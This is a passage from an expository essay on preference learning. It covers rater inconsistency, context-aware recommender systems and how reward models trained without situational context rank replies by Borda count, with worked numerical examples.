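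In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent, or 20%. The median person, however, was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, so the people who contributed the most pairs must have been much steadier than the rest. In 44 of the 136 cases the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical, and Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into four types:

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Share of the 44 | Example |
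|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real opinion, only an answer to complete the task | 57% | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | 32% | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | 9% | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
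| Genuine preference | A real attitude, here one not yet settled | 2% | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, fixing the task where it causes artifacts, interpreting constructed preferences with caution, and training on genuine preferences. The percentages cover only cases already known to be inconsistent, so we cannot conclude that 57% of all ratings are empty. The sorting also relied partly on content. An inconsistency counted as a non-attitude if the reply offered no plausible basis for a preference, so it is unsurprising that every inconsistency about a greeting or a thank-you fell into that group.

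The situation may explain some of these cases. The matched ratings had the same prompt, reply and model, but the conversation before them could differ. One person thanked the model for its advice and scored its "You're welcome" at 100 once and 50 another time. They may have had no opinion about the phrase, or the advice may have been worse the second time.

Constructed preferences are even harder to place in the equation. If Ana cares most about speed in every outage and about detail in every evening of study, her judgments are regular even though she makes them on the spot, so they count as an interaction. If chance determines which consideration comes to mind, they count as error. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks miss one kind of problem. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every check, even if the researchers meant something else.

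PluriHarms has three pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words, though it contains no identical repeats. There were 281 cases where one person rated both prompts in a pair. The two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

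Ghafouri and colleagues found that such errors do not average out over many people in PluriHarms, because the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so developers could not use them to screen out inconsistent raters.

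The 18.6% measures how much the labels depend on who supplies them, but it does not establish which labels are better. The scale could produce part of the pattern. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while someone with moderate views can move 15 points in either direction. Filtering by consistency might therefore remove some moderate raters along with the careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

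Few studies retest people's choices between the same replies, and those that do are small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of them.

### The spread of tastes in 128,317 votes

People can have stable tastes even if their individual judgments vary, just as behavior that varies from moment to moment can have a stable average. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated how much users' tastes differ, using 128,317 votes from Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for one. Their statistical model resembles the Bradley-Terry formula, but a reply's score depends on features such as accuracy, length, tables and emoji, and the weight of each feature can vary with the prompt and the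 user.

The preference for longer replies depends about equally on the prompt and the user. When two replies differ in length by one standard deviation, a user with average tastes picks the longer one 60% of the time. This rises to 67% for a user whose liking for length is one standard deviation above average, and to 66% for a prompt that is one standard deviation higher on the most relevant of three prompt scores. Only 9% of users prefer shorter replies. The preference for tables depends much more on the user than on the prompt. The average user mildly favors them, but 42% of users would rather have the same reply without one.

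Fradkin and colleagues then simulated how much it helps to know the user. They took ten models' replies to each prompt and compared ways of choosing among them with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in their sample. Choosing the reply that suited average tastes won 54% of the time, and choosing for the individual user won 65%. By their measure of how much users like a reply, knowing the user accounted for 69% of the total gain.

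But Fradkin and colleagues did not follow the same users over time. Arena links only some votes to the same voter, mostly within one sitting, and their model treats every vote as independent. If Ana votes for a short reply during an outage and a long one in the evening, she counts as two users with different tastes. The estimated spread can therefore include lasting taste, the interaction, and any part of the situation that the prompt does not reveal, such as being in a hurry. Fradkin and colleagues say they cannot separate lasting tastes from changes between votes, and that repeated choices by the same users over a longer period would let them do so.

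The value of remembering a user depends on that separation. In another simulation, a platform that learns from 40 of a user's choices closes 58% of the gap between serving average tastes and knowing the user's own. The simulation assumes that tastes stay fixed from prompt to prompt. If half of the spread came from the circumstances of each vote, those 40 choices would predict the next one much less accurately.

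### Users' own explanations

Asking people what they want, and when, would be easier than watching them choose. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) tested how well asking works for email. They wrote 16 scenarios that varied in urgency, the effort needed to write the email, the sender's importance, and whether the email was routine or new. Fifty people each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose the one in which they would rather have an AI draft the email. Afterwards, they ranked the four factors by importance.

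Effort predicted the choices best, correlating .60 with how strongly people preferred help in a scenario. The correlation for urgency was about zero, yet people ranked urgency first. They mentioned it in 66% of their closing reflections but only 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing.

Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion. People ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average. Weighting the factors by what people said also predicted their choices only slightly less well than weighting them by behavior. The stated weights predicted 57.7% of choices, equal weights 58.9%, and behavioral weights 61.3%. The difference between stated and behavioral weights was 27 of 750 comparisons, and the behavioral weights had the advantage of coming from the participants' own choices.

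The zero for urgency may also reflect an interaction, because Lai and colleagues calculated it from preferences pooled over all 50 people. If Ana wants help with urgent emails because it saves time, and Ben avoids it because he has no time to check the draft, their preferences cancel out, though both could be right that urgency matters to them. Lai and colleagues also compared each person's ranking with that person's own choices, and found little agreement even among people comfortable with AI (a correlation of .09). But 15 choices are few for estimating four weights, and nobody judged the same pair twice.

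### A design that would measure the shares

No published study appears to have asked the same people to judge replies in the same set of situations more than once. A company that runs an assistant could easily afford such a study, as could a university group with a budget for online participants.

Researchers might give 300 people the same eight situations, such as fixing a server against a countdown, studying a new subject without a deadline, or writing to a grieving colleague. In each situation, participants would make four choices between replies that have the same content but differ in one feature, such as a length of 50 or 400 words. Their score for that situation would be the number of times they picked the longer reply, from 0 to 4. Two weeks later, they would repeat the situations with new questions, so that they could not answer from memory.

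Two correlations would then give a first estimate of the shares. The correlation between scores from the same situation in different sessions reflects both the person effect and the interaction, while the correlation across different situations and sessions reflects only the person effect. If the first is .60 and the second is .25, then among people in the same situation, 25% of the variance comes from the person, 35% from the interaction and 40% from error. Comparing the averages of the eight situations gives the situation's own effect. If that effect adds as much variance as the other three sources combined, their shares are halved and the ICC is about .13.

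A mixed model, which estimates all the variances at once, would do this more precisely. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings by language models, includes a separate term for every factor and every combination of factors. Adapted to users, its formula becomes:

score ~ 1 + (1|user) + (1|situation) + (1|session) + (1|user:situation) + (1|user:session) + (1|situation:session)

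Each term in parentheses represents one source of variance, and the residual is whatever remains. If someone has a bad day and wants less text in every situation, the term for user and session would capture that separately from their lasting preferences. The method also works when participants skip some questions. In the tutorial's simulated data, deleting 3% of the ratings at random did not noticeably change any share of variance.

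Researchers would need to choose the situations carefully. Using eight emergencies would make users' circumstances look more alike than they are, and Lai and colleagues' results suggest that researchers should not include only the circumstances users consider important. Drawing situations from an assistant's logs, in proportion to how often they occur, would make the shares apply to ordinary use.

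A countdown in a study also puts people under less pressure than a broken server does. The same participants could therefore install an assistant that occasionally offers a short and a long reply during their own work and asks what they are doing. The situations would then differ between participants, but researchers could see whether the people who choose short replies under a countdown also choose them when something of their own has failed.

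## How recommender systems model context

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which films, products or songs to show each user, face the same ambiguity as an assistant, but with far more data. If Ana plays a cartoon on Saturday afternoon, she may like cartoons, or her children may be sitting next to her. Early systems mostly ignored this difference, but researchers have been building ones that account for it since the early 2000s.

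### From two inputs to three

A conventional recommender estimates the ratings that users have not given yet. Adomavicius and Tuzhilin (2005), in *Incorporating Context into Recommender Systems Using Multidimensional Rating Estimation Methods*, write this as a function:

R: User × Item → Rating

In their example, a user called John Doe gives the film *Gladiator* 7 out of 10. The system knows a limited number of such ratings, estimates the rest, and recommends the films with the highest estimates. It treats the 7 as John Doe's opinion of the film on any day and in any company. Adomavicius and Tuzhilin therefore add inputs such as time, place and companions:

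R: User × Item × Context → Rating

"Context" here means roughly what psychologists call the situation. With this third input, Ana can have one rating for a film when she is alone and another when she is with her children. Adomavicius, Mobasher and colleagues (2011), in *Context-Aware Recommender Systems*, give the example of a parent whose purchases of books for their children may reveal nothing about the books the parent wants for work. They also point out that adapting to the context and adapting to the user are separate abilities. For example, a system could suggest cartoons to everyone watching with children without any data on Ana's own tastes.

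The effect of context is hard to learn from ratings. People seldom rate the same film twice in different company, as Adomavicius and colleagues acknowledge, so a system almost never observes how Ana's opinion of a film changes with the company she is in. It has to estimate the change from her ratings of other films or from other people's ratings.

### Three methods for one choice of film

Suppose Ana watches films alone on weeknights and with her children at the weekend. On a Saturday, when the children are there, a service is choosing between a crime drama and an animated film. If it ignores context, it predicts that she will give the drama 4.0 stars and the animated film 3.0, because most of her ratings come from weeknights.

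One method is to set aside every rating that people gave in other contexts, then run an ordinary recommender on the rest. Parents watching with their children rate the animated film highly, so the recommender ranks it first. Any existing algorithm will work, because the filtered data contain only users, items and ratings. A variant splits Ana's profile into smaller ones, so that "Ana alone" and "Ana with children" become separate users.

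Another method starts with the predictions based on all the data, 4.0 for the drama and 3.0 for the animated film, and then adjusts them for context. *Comparing Context-Aware Recommender Systems in Terms of Accuracy and Diversity* (Panniello, Tuzhilin and Gorgoglione) tests two ways of doing this. Both start by finding users similar to Ana and calculating the share of them who chose each film in the present context. Suppose 1 in 20 chose the drama with children present and 12 in 20 chose the animated film. The service can multiply each prediction by this share, which gives 4.0 × 0.05 = 0.2 for the drama and 3.0 × 0.6 = 1.8 for the animated film. Or it can remove every film whose share is below a threshold, such as 0.1, which would exclude the drama.

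The remaining method is to put context into the model itself. Baltrunas, Ludwig and Ricci (2011), in *Matrix factorization techniques for context aware recommendation*, did this with matrix factorization, a standard technique for predicting ratings. Zheng (2017), in *Interpreting Contextual Effects By Contextual Modeling In Recommender Systems*, describes such models as an ordinary prediction plus a deviation for each part of the context. If each film has its own deviations, the formula is:

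predicted rating = μ + b_u + b_i + p_u · q_i + Σ Dev(i, c_k)

The first four terms are the ordinary prediction. The average of all ratings is μ, while b_u is how generously the user rates and b_i is how much people like the film in general. The lists of numbers p_u and q_i describe the user's tastes and the film's qualities. The system learns both lists from the ratings, and their product is large when the film suits the user. For Ana and the drama, the four terms might be 3.5 − 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 4.0. Dev(i, c_k) is the amount by which one condition, such as "with children", raises or lowers the rating of film *i*. With invented deviations for company and day, the predictions are:

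| | No context | Alone, weeknight | With children, weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime drama | 4.0 | 4.0 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 4.5 | 4.0 − 1.8 − 0.2 = 2.0 |
| Animated film | 3.0 | 3.0 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 2.5 | 3.0 + 1.3 + 0.2 = 4.5 |

A context can improve a recommendation only if it affects some items more than others. In the simplest version that Zheng describes, a condition has the same deviation for every user and film, and a finer version gives each user their own deviation. Either may predict ratings more accurately, but neither can change which film ranks first for a user. If company adds 0.3 stars to every film, the crime drama gets 4.3 and the animated film gets 3.3, so the system still recommends the crime drama when Ana watches with her children. To capture how Ana personally responds to a context, the deviation has to depend on the user, the film and the condition together.

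Tensor factorization makes that possible. It arranges the ratings in a block, with users, films and contexts along its three sides, and learns a list of numbers for each user, film and context. A common version predicts a rating by multiplying the three lists entry by entry and adding up the results, so a context can strengthen or weaken the match between a particular taste and a particular quality of a film. *Weighted Tensor Decompositions for Context-aware Collaborative Filtering* (2025) points out that there are many more ways to break up such a block than a flat table, so designers have more options and a greater risk of choosing a poor one.

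### How splitting thins the data

Suppose the service has 1,000 users, 100 films and 10,000 ratings, or ten ratings per user. Four kinds of company (alone, partner, children, friends) and two kinds of day make eight contexts. If the ratings fall evenly across them, each context has 1,250, or about one per user. Distinguishing between home and cinema doubles the contexts to 16, so a typical user with ten ratings has none in at least six of them.

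Panniello and colleagues measured this in three datasets. In one, 556 students simulated purchases on Amazon over four months and stated at the start of each session what they were shopping for. Without context, 52% of the cells in the table of users and items were empty. Separating personal purchases from gifts raised this to 71%. Further dividing personal purchases by whether they were for work, and gifts by recipient, raised it to 84%.

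Accuracy fell as well. Panniello and colleagues report an F-measure, which is high only if most recommendations are right and the system also finds most of the right items. When the system tried to find every suitable item, dividing contexts more finely lowered the score from 42% to 26% for filtering the data first, and from 48% to 26% for one of the models with built-in context. The score for removing unlikely items afterward fell less, from 47% to 37%, because that method makes its predictions before it uses the context. Some of these losses may have little to do with thin data, since a narrow context also contains fewer purchases for a recommendation to match.

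When a context has too little data, Adomavicius and colleagues suggest widening it, for instance from Saturday to the weekend. Adomavicius and Tuzhilin propose giving a rating less weight the further its context is from the present one. Filtering is the extreme case, in which ratings from any other context get no weight. The model with deviations needs less data because it adds separate effects for company and day. In the example above, it can learn how the presence of children affects a film's rating from about 25 ratings per film, whether people gave them on weeknights or at weekends. But it assumes that this effect is the same on any day.

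### When context adds little

The gains from using context have often been modest. Panniello and colleagues summarize earlier experiments in which filtering the data by context first, or building context into the model, worked only slightly better than ignoring context. Adjusting the predictions for context afterward could be the best approach or the worst, depending on the details.

The ranking of methods also differs between studies. Adomavicius and colleagues describe a 2009 comparison in which multiplying by the probability came first, filtering the data second, and removing unlikely items last. In later tests by Panniello and colleagues, the order was reversed, with average F-measures of 22% for multiplying, 38% for filtering and 47% for removing unlikely items when the system looked for all suitable items. For a shop selling comics, multiplying scored 6%. Someone building a recommender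 would therefore have to test the methods on their own data, and should include a version without context.

Adomavicius and colleagues explain that the benefit of filtering varies because it leaves the system with fewer but more relevant ratings, and which effect is stronger depends on the context. Filtering might help with films seen at the cinema on a weekend but hurt with films watched at home. They therefore favor using the ordinary recommender by default and filtering only where that proves more accurate.

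It is also hard to know which contexts to record. Zheng notes that few datasets include context, partly for privacy reasons, and that most of those that do come from surveys and are small or sparse. Some systems ask users which conditions affect their choices, but the answers may be unreliable, as they were about the importance of urgency in Lai and colleagues' study of email.

### Inferring context from the current session

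Most services do not know who is watching, so a session-based recommender estimates what the user wants now from what they have just done. In a typical design, a recurrent neural network processes the user's clicks in order and, after each one, updates a list of numbers that summarizes the session so far. The system uses this list to score the items that might come next. If Ana looks at two cartoons and then a film about a talking bear, the system will give children's films higher scores, although nothing in it represents her children.

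This works well for predicting clicks. *Disentangling Long and Short-Term Interests for Recommendation* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of recommender using data from 36,915 users of the Chinese shopping site Taobao over nine days and 60,813 users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou over seven. More than 31% of the items users interacted with were in the same category as the previous item. The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it scores an item the user clicked above one the user did not.

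| Model | Interests it represents | Taobao | Kuaishou |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | Long-term | .7483 | .6403 |
| GRU4REC | Short-term | .8635 | .8156 |
| SURGE | Short-term | .8906 | .8525 |
| SLi-Rec | Both | .8664 | .7978 |
| CLSR | Both, with separate supervision | .8953 | .8563 |

SLi-Rec represents both long-term and short-term interests but performs worse than SURGE, which represents only short-term interests. Zheng and colleagues argue that SLi-Rec confuses the two, and they designed CLSR to separate them.

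### A model of long-term and short-term interests

CLSR represents every item as an embedding of 40 numbers and passes the user's history through two encoders, networks that each condense it into a single embedding. The long-term encoder weights each item in the history by comparing it with an embedding that identifies the user, then outputs the weighted average of the items. The short-term encoder processes the history in order with a recurrent network, which also receives the time between clicks, and outputs a weighted average of the network's successive states.

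Two encoders, one meant for long-term interests and one for short-term interests, will not necessarily separate the two. Both read the same clicks, and nobody has labeled any click as a lasting interest or a passing one. Suppose the output meant to be long-term is 60% long-term and 40% short-term, and the other output is the reverse. A system that gives the first output 80% of the weight and the second 20% will then give long-term interests only 56% and short-term interests 44%.

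CLSR therefore derives substitute labels, called proxies, from the user's history. The long-term proxy is the average embedding of every item in the history. The short-term proxy is the average embedding of the last three items on Taobao, or the last five on Kuaishou. Using only the last item worsened the ranking on Taobao, probably because a single click is often noise.

During training, the long-term output has to be closer to the long-term proxy than to the short-term one, and the short-term output has to be closer to its own proxy. Two more comparisons run in the other direction, so that each proxy has to be closer to its own encoder's output than to the other's. On Taobao, the penalty for each comparison is:

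penalty = max(distance to the right one − distance to the wrong one + margin, 0)

If the correct match is at a distance of 0.5 and the wrong one at 0.8, a margin of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.2. The penalty reaches zero once the correct match is closer by the full margin. The method doesn't require the long-term and short-term outputs to differ, because someone who only ever buys clothes has the same interest in both. When Zheng and colleagues added such a requirement, the AUC fell by 0.01.

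The model then combines the two outputs:

combined interest = α × long-term + (1 − α) × short-term

A small network chooses α, a number between 0 and 1, for each candidate item based on the user's history, the candidate and both interests. A sports lover who has just looked at several books may still click on a bicycle, so the long-term interest should count for more when the candidate is a bicycle than when it is another book. A final network estimates the probability of a click. Adjusting α this way predicted clicks better than any fixed value Zheng and colleagues tried.

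CLSR's lead over SURGE is small, at 0.0047 on Taobao and 0.0038 on Kuaishou. On NDCG@2, which measures how well a model fills the top two places in its list, it leads by 4.5% on Taobao and 0.5% on Kuaishou. The 10.7% gain reported in the paper's introduction is the lead over GRU4REC on Taobao. The proxies seem to contribute, since removing the comparisons with them lowered a related accuracy measure on Kuaishou by more than 0.01, about as much as CLSR's lead over SURGE on that measure.

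Shuffling each user's history removes the information about what is recent. On Taobao, this lowered CLSR's AUC for predicting clicks from .8885 to .8413 but raised it for purchases from .8616 to .8790. Clicks apparently depend more on the moment, and purchases more on what the person generally likes. SLi-Rec showed the same pattern, so the difference comes from how people behave rather than from CLSR's design.

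The "long-term" average covers nine days at most, so someone who spends that time furnishing a new flat will appear to have a lasting interest in lamps. The study shows that separating this longer average from the last few clicks helps predict what people do next, but neither necessarily corresponds to a trait or a situation.

### Language models as recommenders

A language model can read a description of the user and a record of the session as ordinary text, so designers no longer have to reduce the context to a few variables beforehand, but they still have to decide what the description should contain. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of description using OPeRA, a dataset that combines detailed records of Amazon shopping sessions with interviews, surveys and personality assessments of the same people. A model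 read the session so far and predicted the user's exact next action, such as a click on a particular button. The table gives the share of actions it predicted correctly, out of 985 actions from 15 users.

| Description of the user | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 19.1% |
| Interviews, demographics and personality assessments | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Persona inferred from shopping behavior | 11.8% | 25.7% |

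The fixed profile made both models slightly worse than no profile, although the paper's text states that it helped. The differences were 3 and 20 predictions out of 985, which could be chance. Still, the profile did not visibly help the models predict the next click, even though it included what people had told interviewers about themselves and their reasons for buying things.

To build the other persona, a language model reconstructed the options each page had offered, inferred the user's beliefs from their choice, and combined up to 50 of these inferences into a description. This took about 622 calls to the model and cost about $79 per user. Chen and colleagues suggest that this persona works better because it refers to specific episodes, while the fixed profile consists of abstract traits. They concede that the persona's format may also happen to suit the task.

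A simpler explanation for the persona's advantage in the next-action test is that it may have been built from the same sessions used to test it. Chen and colleagues held some sessions back when they tested predictions of product categories, but they do not describe doing so for the next-action test. The 15 users in that test had six sessions each on average, close to the average of 6.3 from which the pipeline built a persona. If the sessions overlapped, the persona could contain traces of the actions it was supposed to predict. Its advantage was smaller in the category test, where this could not happen. The persona's top three categories included a correct one for all 27 users, compared with 24 users for a method that always named the most popular categories. On another measure of accuracy, the persona only tied with a language model that reasoned directly from the raw sessions.

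Chen and colleagues conclude that personality may explain broad attitudes better than it predicts specific actions. That agrees with the history of the person-situation debate, but their own evidence that personality explains attitudes is weak. The inferred personas scored 76.6% on a survey of shopping attitudes, where each answer loses a quarter of a point for every step it is off on a five-point scale. Under this scoring, answering "3" to every question would guarantee at least 50%.

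In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to separate lasting preferences from temporary ones before a language model uses them. Their benchmark draws on more than a million social media events covering 200 users and 30 days. It labels interests tied to a trip, a purchase or a medical consultation as short-term intents, because they can expire when the situation ends. The label depends partly on the amount of evidence. An explicit action, such as a like, counts for one point, and an implicit one, such as a long view, counts for half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, while a short-term intent needs only three.

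Nearly 64% of the events are skips, which are especially ambiguous. Someone may scroll past a video because they dislike it or because their bus has arrived. Jiang and colleagues treat skips as a sign of dislike only if a user skips many similar items within a short time. Reranking recommendations is one of the hardest tasks in the benchmark for current AI agents.

The benchmark is a limited record of individual people. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools about ten people with similar interests and draws each artificial user's events from the pool. An apparent change in one user's preferences between Monday and Saturday may therefore reflect two different people. A month is also too short to show that a preference endures, and 20 likes could all come from planning one holiday.

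### What carries over to assistants

The recommender methods most useful to an assistant are those for handling sparse data. Ana may have only two server outages a year, but thousands of other users have them too. The assistant could learn from all of them that people want shorter answers during an outage, and adjust for Ana's stronger reaction once it has seen her in several. Until then, the broader category "urgent work" may predict her preferences better than "server outage". Where splitting her history by situation does not improve predictions, the assistant can use her overall preferences, as a recommender can fall back on a model that ignores context.

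An assistant can also learn the situation more easily because it is already in a conversation. Recommenders can ask too, as in the experiment with the 556 students, but most have to rely on clicks. Ana may mention the outage in her first message. If she doesn't, the assistant can ask whether she wants a quick fix or a full explanation, and her answer can replace many guesses. But a question takes up Ana's time when she has the least to spare, and an assistant that asked before every reply would be tiresome.

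The catalog is harder to replicate in an assistant. Thousands of people can rate the same film, so a recommender can learn how the presence of children changes that film's appeal. An assistant composes a new reply each time, so it has no earlier ratings of that reply. It would have to estimate deviations for features such as length, tone and the number of jokes, much as Fradkin and colleagues' model of votes gives weights to features of replies. Adjusting afterward is also more limited. An assistant could write five drafts and pick the one that best suits an outage, but if all five are 400 words long, reranking can't produce the 50 words that Ana wants. However, an assistant can offer combinations that no catalog contains, such as a two-line fix now and an explanation once the server is running.

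The lesson about recency needs the most caution. Recency predicts clicks well because situations usually last. For example, a message about an outage is likely to follow another message about the same outage. But situations also end and come back. On Saturday, the best guide to what Ana wants to watch is what she watched the previous Saturday, even though the last three films in her history are crime dramas she watched on Thursday and Friday. A recent change can also be permanent. If Ben starts asking for more detail because he has changed jobs, a model like CLSR will at first treat this as a short-term interest.

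## What a reward model learns when the situation is missing

A recommender that ignores who is watching blends Ana's weeknight tastes with her weekend ones. A standard reward model receives only a prompt and a reply, so it similarly blends the choices she makes during outages with those she makes when she has time. From this mixture, the model learns something other than the average of what people want.

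### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's judgment but is not given to the reward model. Examples include who the annotator is, the day of the week, the criterion they applied, and random lapses of judgment. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explicitly includes situational factors in hidden context. Most of this research is about disagreement between people, but the mathematics is the same wherever the variation comes from. The pooled choices can look identical whether 60% of users always want short replies or every user wants them 60% of the time.

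Whether a fact is hidden depends on the prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset of comparisons judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness. At first the models could infer the criterion, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke harmful behavior. To hide it, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. Similarly, "the site is down, how do I restart nginx?" reveals most of Ana's situation, while "how do I restart nginx?" reveals almost none.

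Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, list several unstated assumptions that developers make. One is that a reward function remains a good training target even though preferences shift with time and context. They also ask whether paid raters' choices carry over to users. A rater comparing replies about nginx has no broken server, so the data may come from a situation that Ana is never in.

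Annotators often disagree about length. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of replies. Preferences diverged in 39% of the pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and found that length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of cases in the first dataset and 44% in the second. Underspecified prompts contributed to 20% and 22%. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the replies were 356 and 53 words long.

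Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to individual taste, but their data cannot rule out the situation as a cause. Annotators might disagree about the necklace because some imagine a customer standing in a shop and others imagine someone planning a birthday.

### A vote among situations

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning ranks replies by *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer a reply to another one. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each reply any score. Ranking by expected utility would instead average how much each reply is worth to people.

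*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best-fitting reward model ranks replies by their average win rate. At the best fit, each reply's predicted average win rate equals its average win rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so a reply that wins more often must have a higher score. The calculation doesn't include how strongly people prefer the winner, because a comparison doesn't record it.

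Suppose users are rushed in 60% of conversations and exploring a subject in the other 40%. They value short, medium and long replies as follows, and always choose the one they value more:

| Reply | Value if rushed | Value if exploring | Expected utility | Summed win rates | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | +0.27 |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 | 0 |
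| Long | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | −0.27 |

The medium reply is the best single choice across situations, but the reward model ranks the short one first. Users prefer the short reply by only 0.1 when they are rushed, and the medium reply by 0.9 when they are exploring. Each choice counts once regardless of how strong the preference is, so the short reply ranks first because users are rushed more often.

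A gap of 0.27 points looks harmless, but training can magnify it. In an idealized version of the training that Halpern and colleagues describe, the assistant's new probability of writing a reply is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × score)

where β is larger when developers let the assistant move further from the original model. If all three lengths start out equally likely, short replies rise to 43% with β = 1 and to 93% with β = 10. In the second case the average value to users is about 0.62. Always writing medium replies would give 0.9, and an assistant that knew the situation could reach 1 by writing short replies for rushed users and long ones for the rest.

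A different voting rule would not solve this problem. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which would make the short reply the unanimous winner and discard the preferences from the 40% of conversations in which it is worthless. Nash learning from human feedback trains the assistant, without scores, to write replies that people prefer to any alternative. It would also choose the short reply, which beats each of the others in 60% of conversations.

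The Borda ranking also depends on which replies people compare. If we add a mediocre reply worth 0.5 to everyone, medium always beats it, short beats it 60% of the time and long beats it 40% of the time. The totals become 2.0 for medium, 1.8 for short and 1.2 for long, so medium now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favor broadly acceptable replies, as it does here. But they warn that the set of candidates depends partly on what a language model happened to generate, and that adding near-duplicates of one reply can shift the scores of the others.

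Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking still matches expected utility if the hidden influences act like independent random noise, equally large for every reply. Ana's whims therefore slow learning but do not normally bias the ranking. Bias comes from circumstances that favor some replies over others, as being in a hurry favors short ones.

### When the mix of situations changes

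If 40% of users are rushed and 60% are exploring, the summed win rates are 0.8 for short, 1.0 for medium and 1.2 for long. The long reply now ranks first, while the expected utility of medium is still 0.9. If a share *p* of conversations is rushed, the totals are 2*p* for short, 1 for medium and 2(1 − *p*) for long, so the learned favorite switches from long to short as *p* passes 50%. Medium is the best single reply by expected utility whenever *p* is between 10% and 90%.

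Suppose a company collects comparisons on weekdays, when 60% of its users are rushed, but people also use the assistant at the weekend, when 60% are exploring. At the weekend, the short reply is worth 0.4 on average, less than either of the other replies. The reward model's ranking matches 60% of users' choices on weekdays but only 40% at the weekend, which is worse than guessing.

Tests on more weekday data would not reveal the problem. A model that is not given the situation can reach at most 60% accuracy on those comparisons, so the developers would have no reason to think the ranking was wrong.

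### Two users with the same preferences

Learning from each user separately helps avoid this problem when users differ, but it allows a second error, in which the system treats a preference that comes from the user's situation as a stable trait.

Suppose Ana and Ben, unlike in the earlier examples, have identical preferences. Both want 100 words during an outage and 350 during an evening of study. The assistant talks to Ana only during outages at work, and to Ben only when he studies in his free time in the evening. It builds a *persona* for each, a stored description meant to capture a user's lasting traits. It records in Ana's persona that she likes replies of about 100 words, and in Ben's that he likes about 350.

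As long as nothing changes, Ana and Ben both get exactly what they want. Then Ana starts an evening course and Ben goes on call. Ana gets 100 words when she wants 350, and Ben gets 350 when he wants 100, so each reply is off by 250 words. An assistant without personas that always wrote 225 words would have been off by only 125.

The personas would have passed any test on new conversations from the same situations, because Ana's next outage resembles her last one. The ICC would also be misleading. It equals 1 because all the variance in these data lies between Ana and Ben, even though the true person effect is zero.

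### Why more of the same data does not help

Data from another thousand outages would not correct Ana's persona, because it still would not show whether she wants brevity in general or only during outages. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this problem in terms of causal inference. Users write their own prompts, so the same facts about a person can influence both what they ask and which reply they prefer. For example, medical experts ask about niche topics and also prefer technical answers. To separate the two influences, a developer generally needs *overlap*, meaning that every kind of user has some chance of appearing with every kind of prompt, and the data on Ana and Ben lacks it.

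Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens without overlap, using a relabeled version of the helpfulness and harmlessness data. They simulated one group of users who cared only about helpfulness and another who cared only about harmlessness, and varied how often each group's prompts matched its concern. They trained three kinds of reward model, all of which received the user's concern as an input. When prompts and concerns always matched in training, the models did well on new examples of the combinations they had seen, but their accuracy on the other combinations was just below 55%, barely better than guessing.

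Accuracy on those combinations rose as the training data included more of them. Two of the designs made better use of limited overlap than the simplest one, but no design could make up for having no overlap.

If the overlap is small but not zero, more data can help, but slowly. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the correlation between a reply's truthfulness and how well it followed instructions. They then tested reward models on examples in which the two qualities conflicted. Accuracy was 64.5% after training with no correlation and 57.8% after training with a correlation of 0.9.

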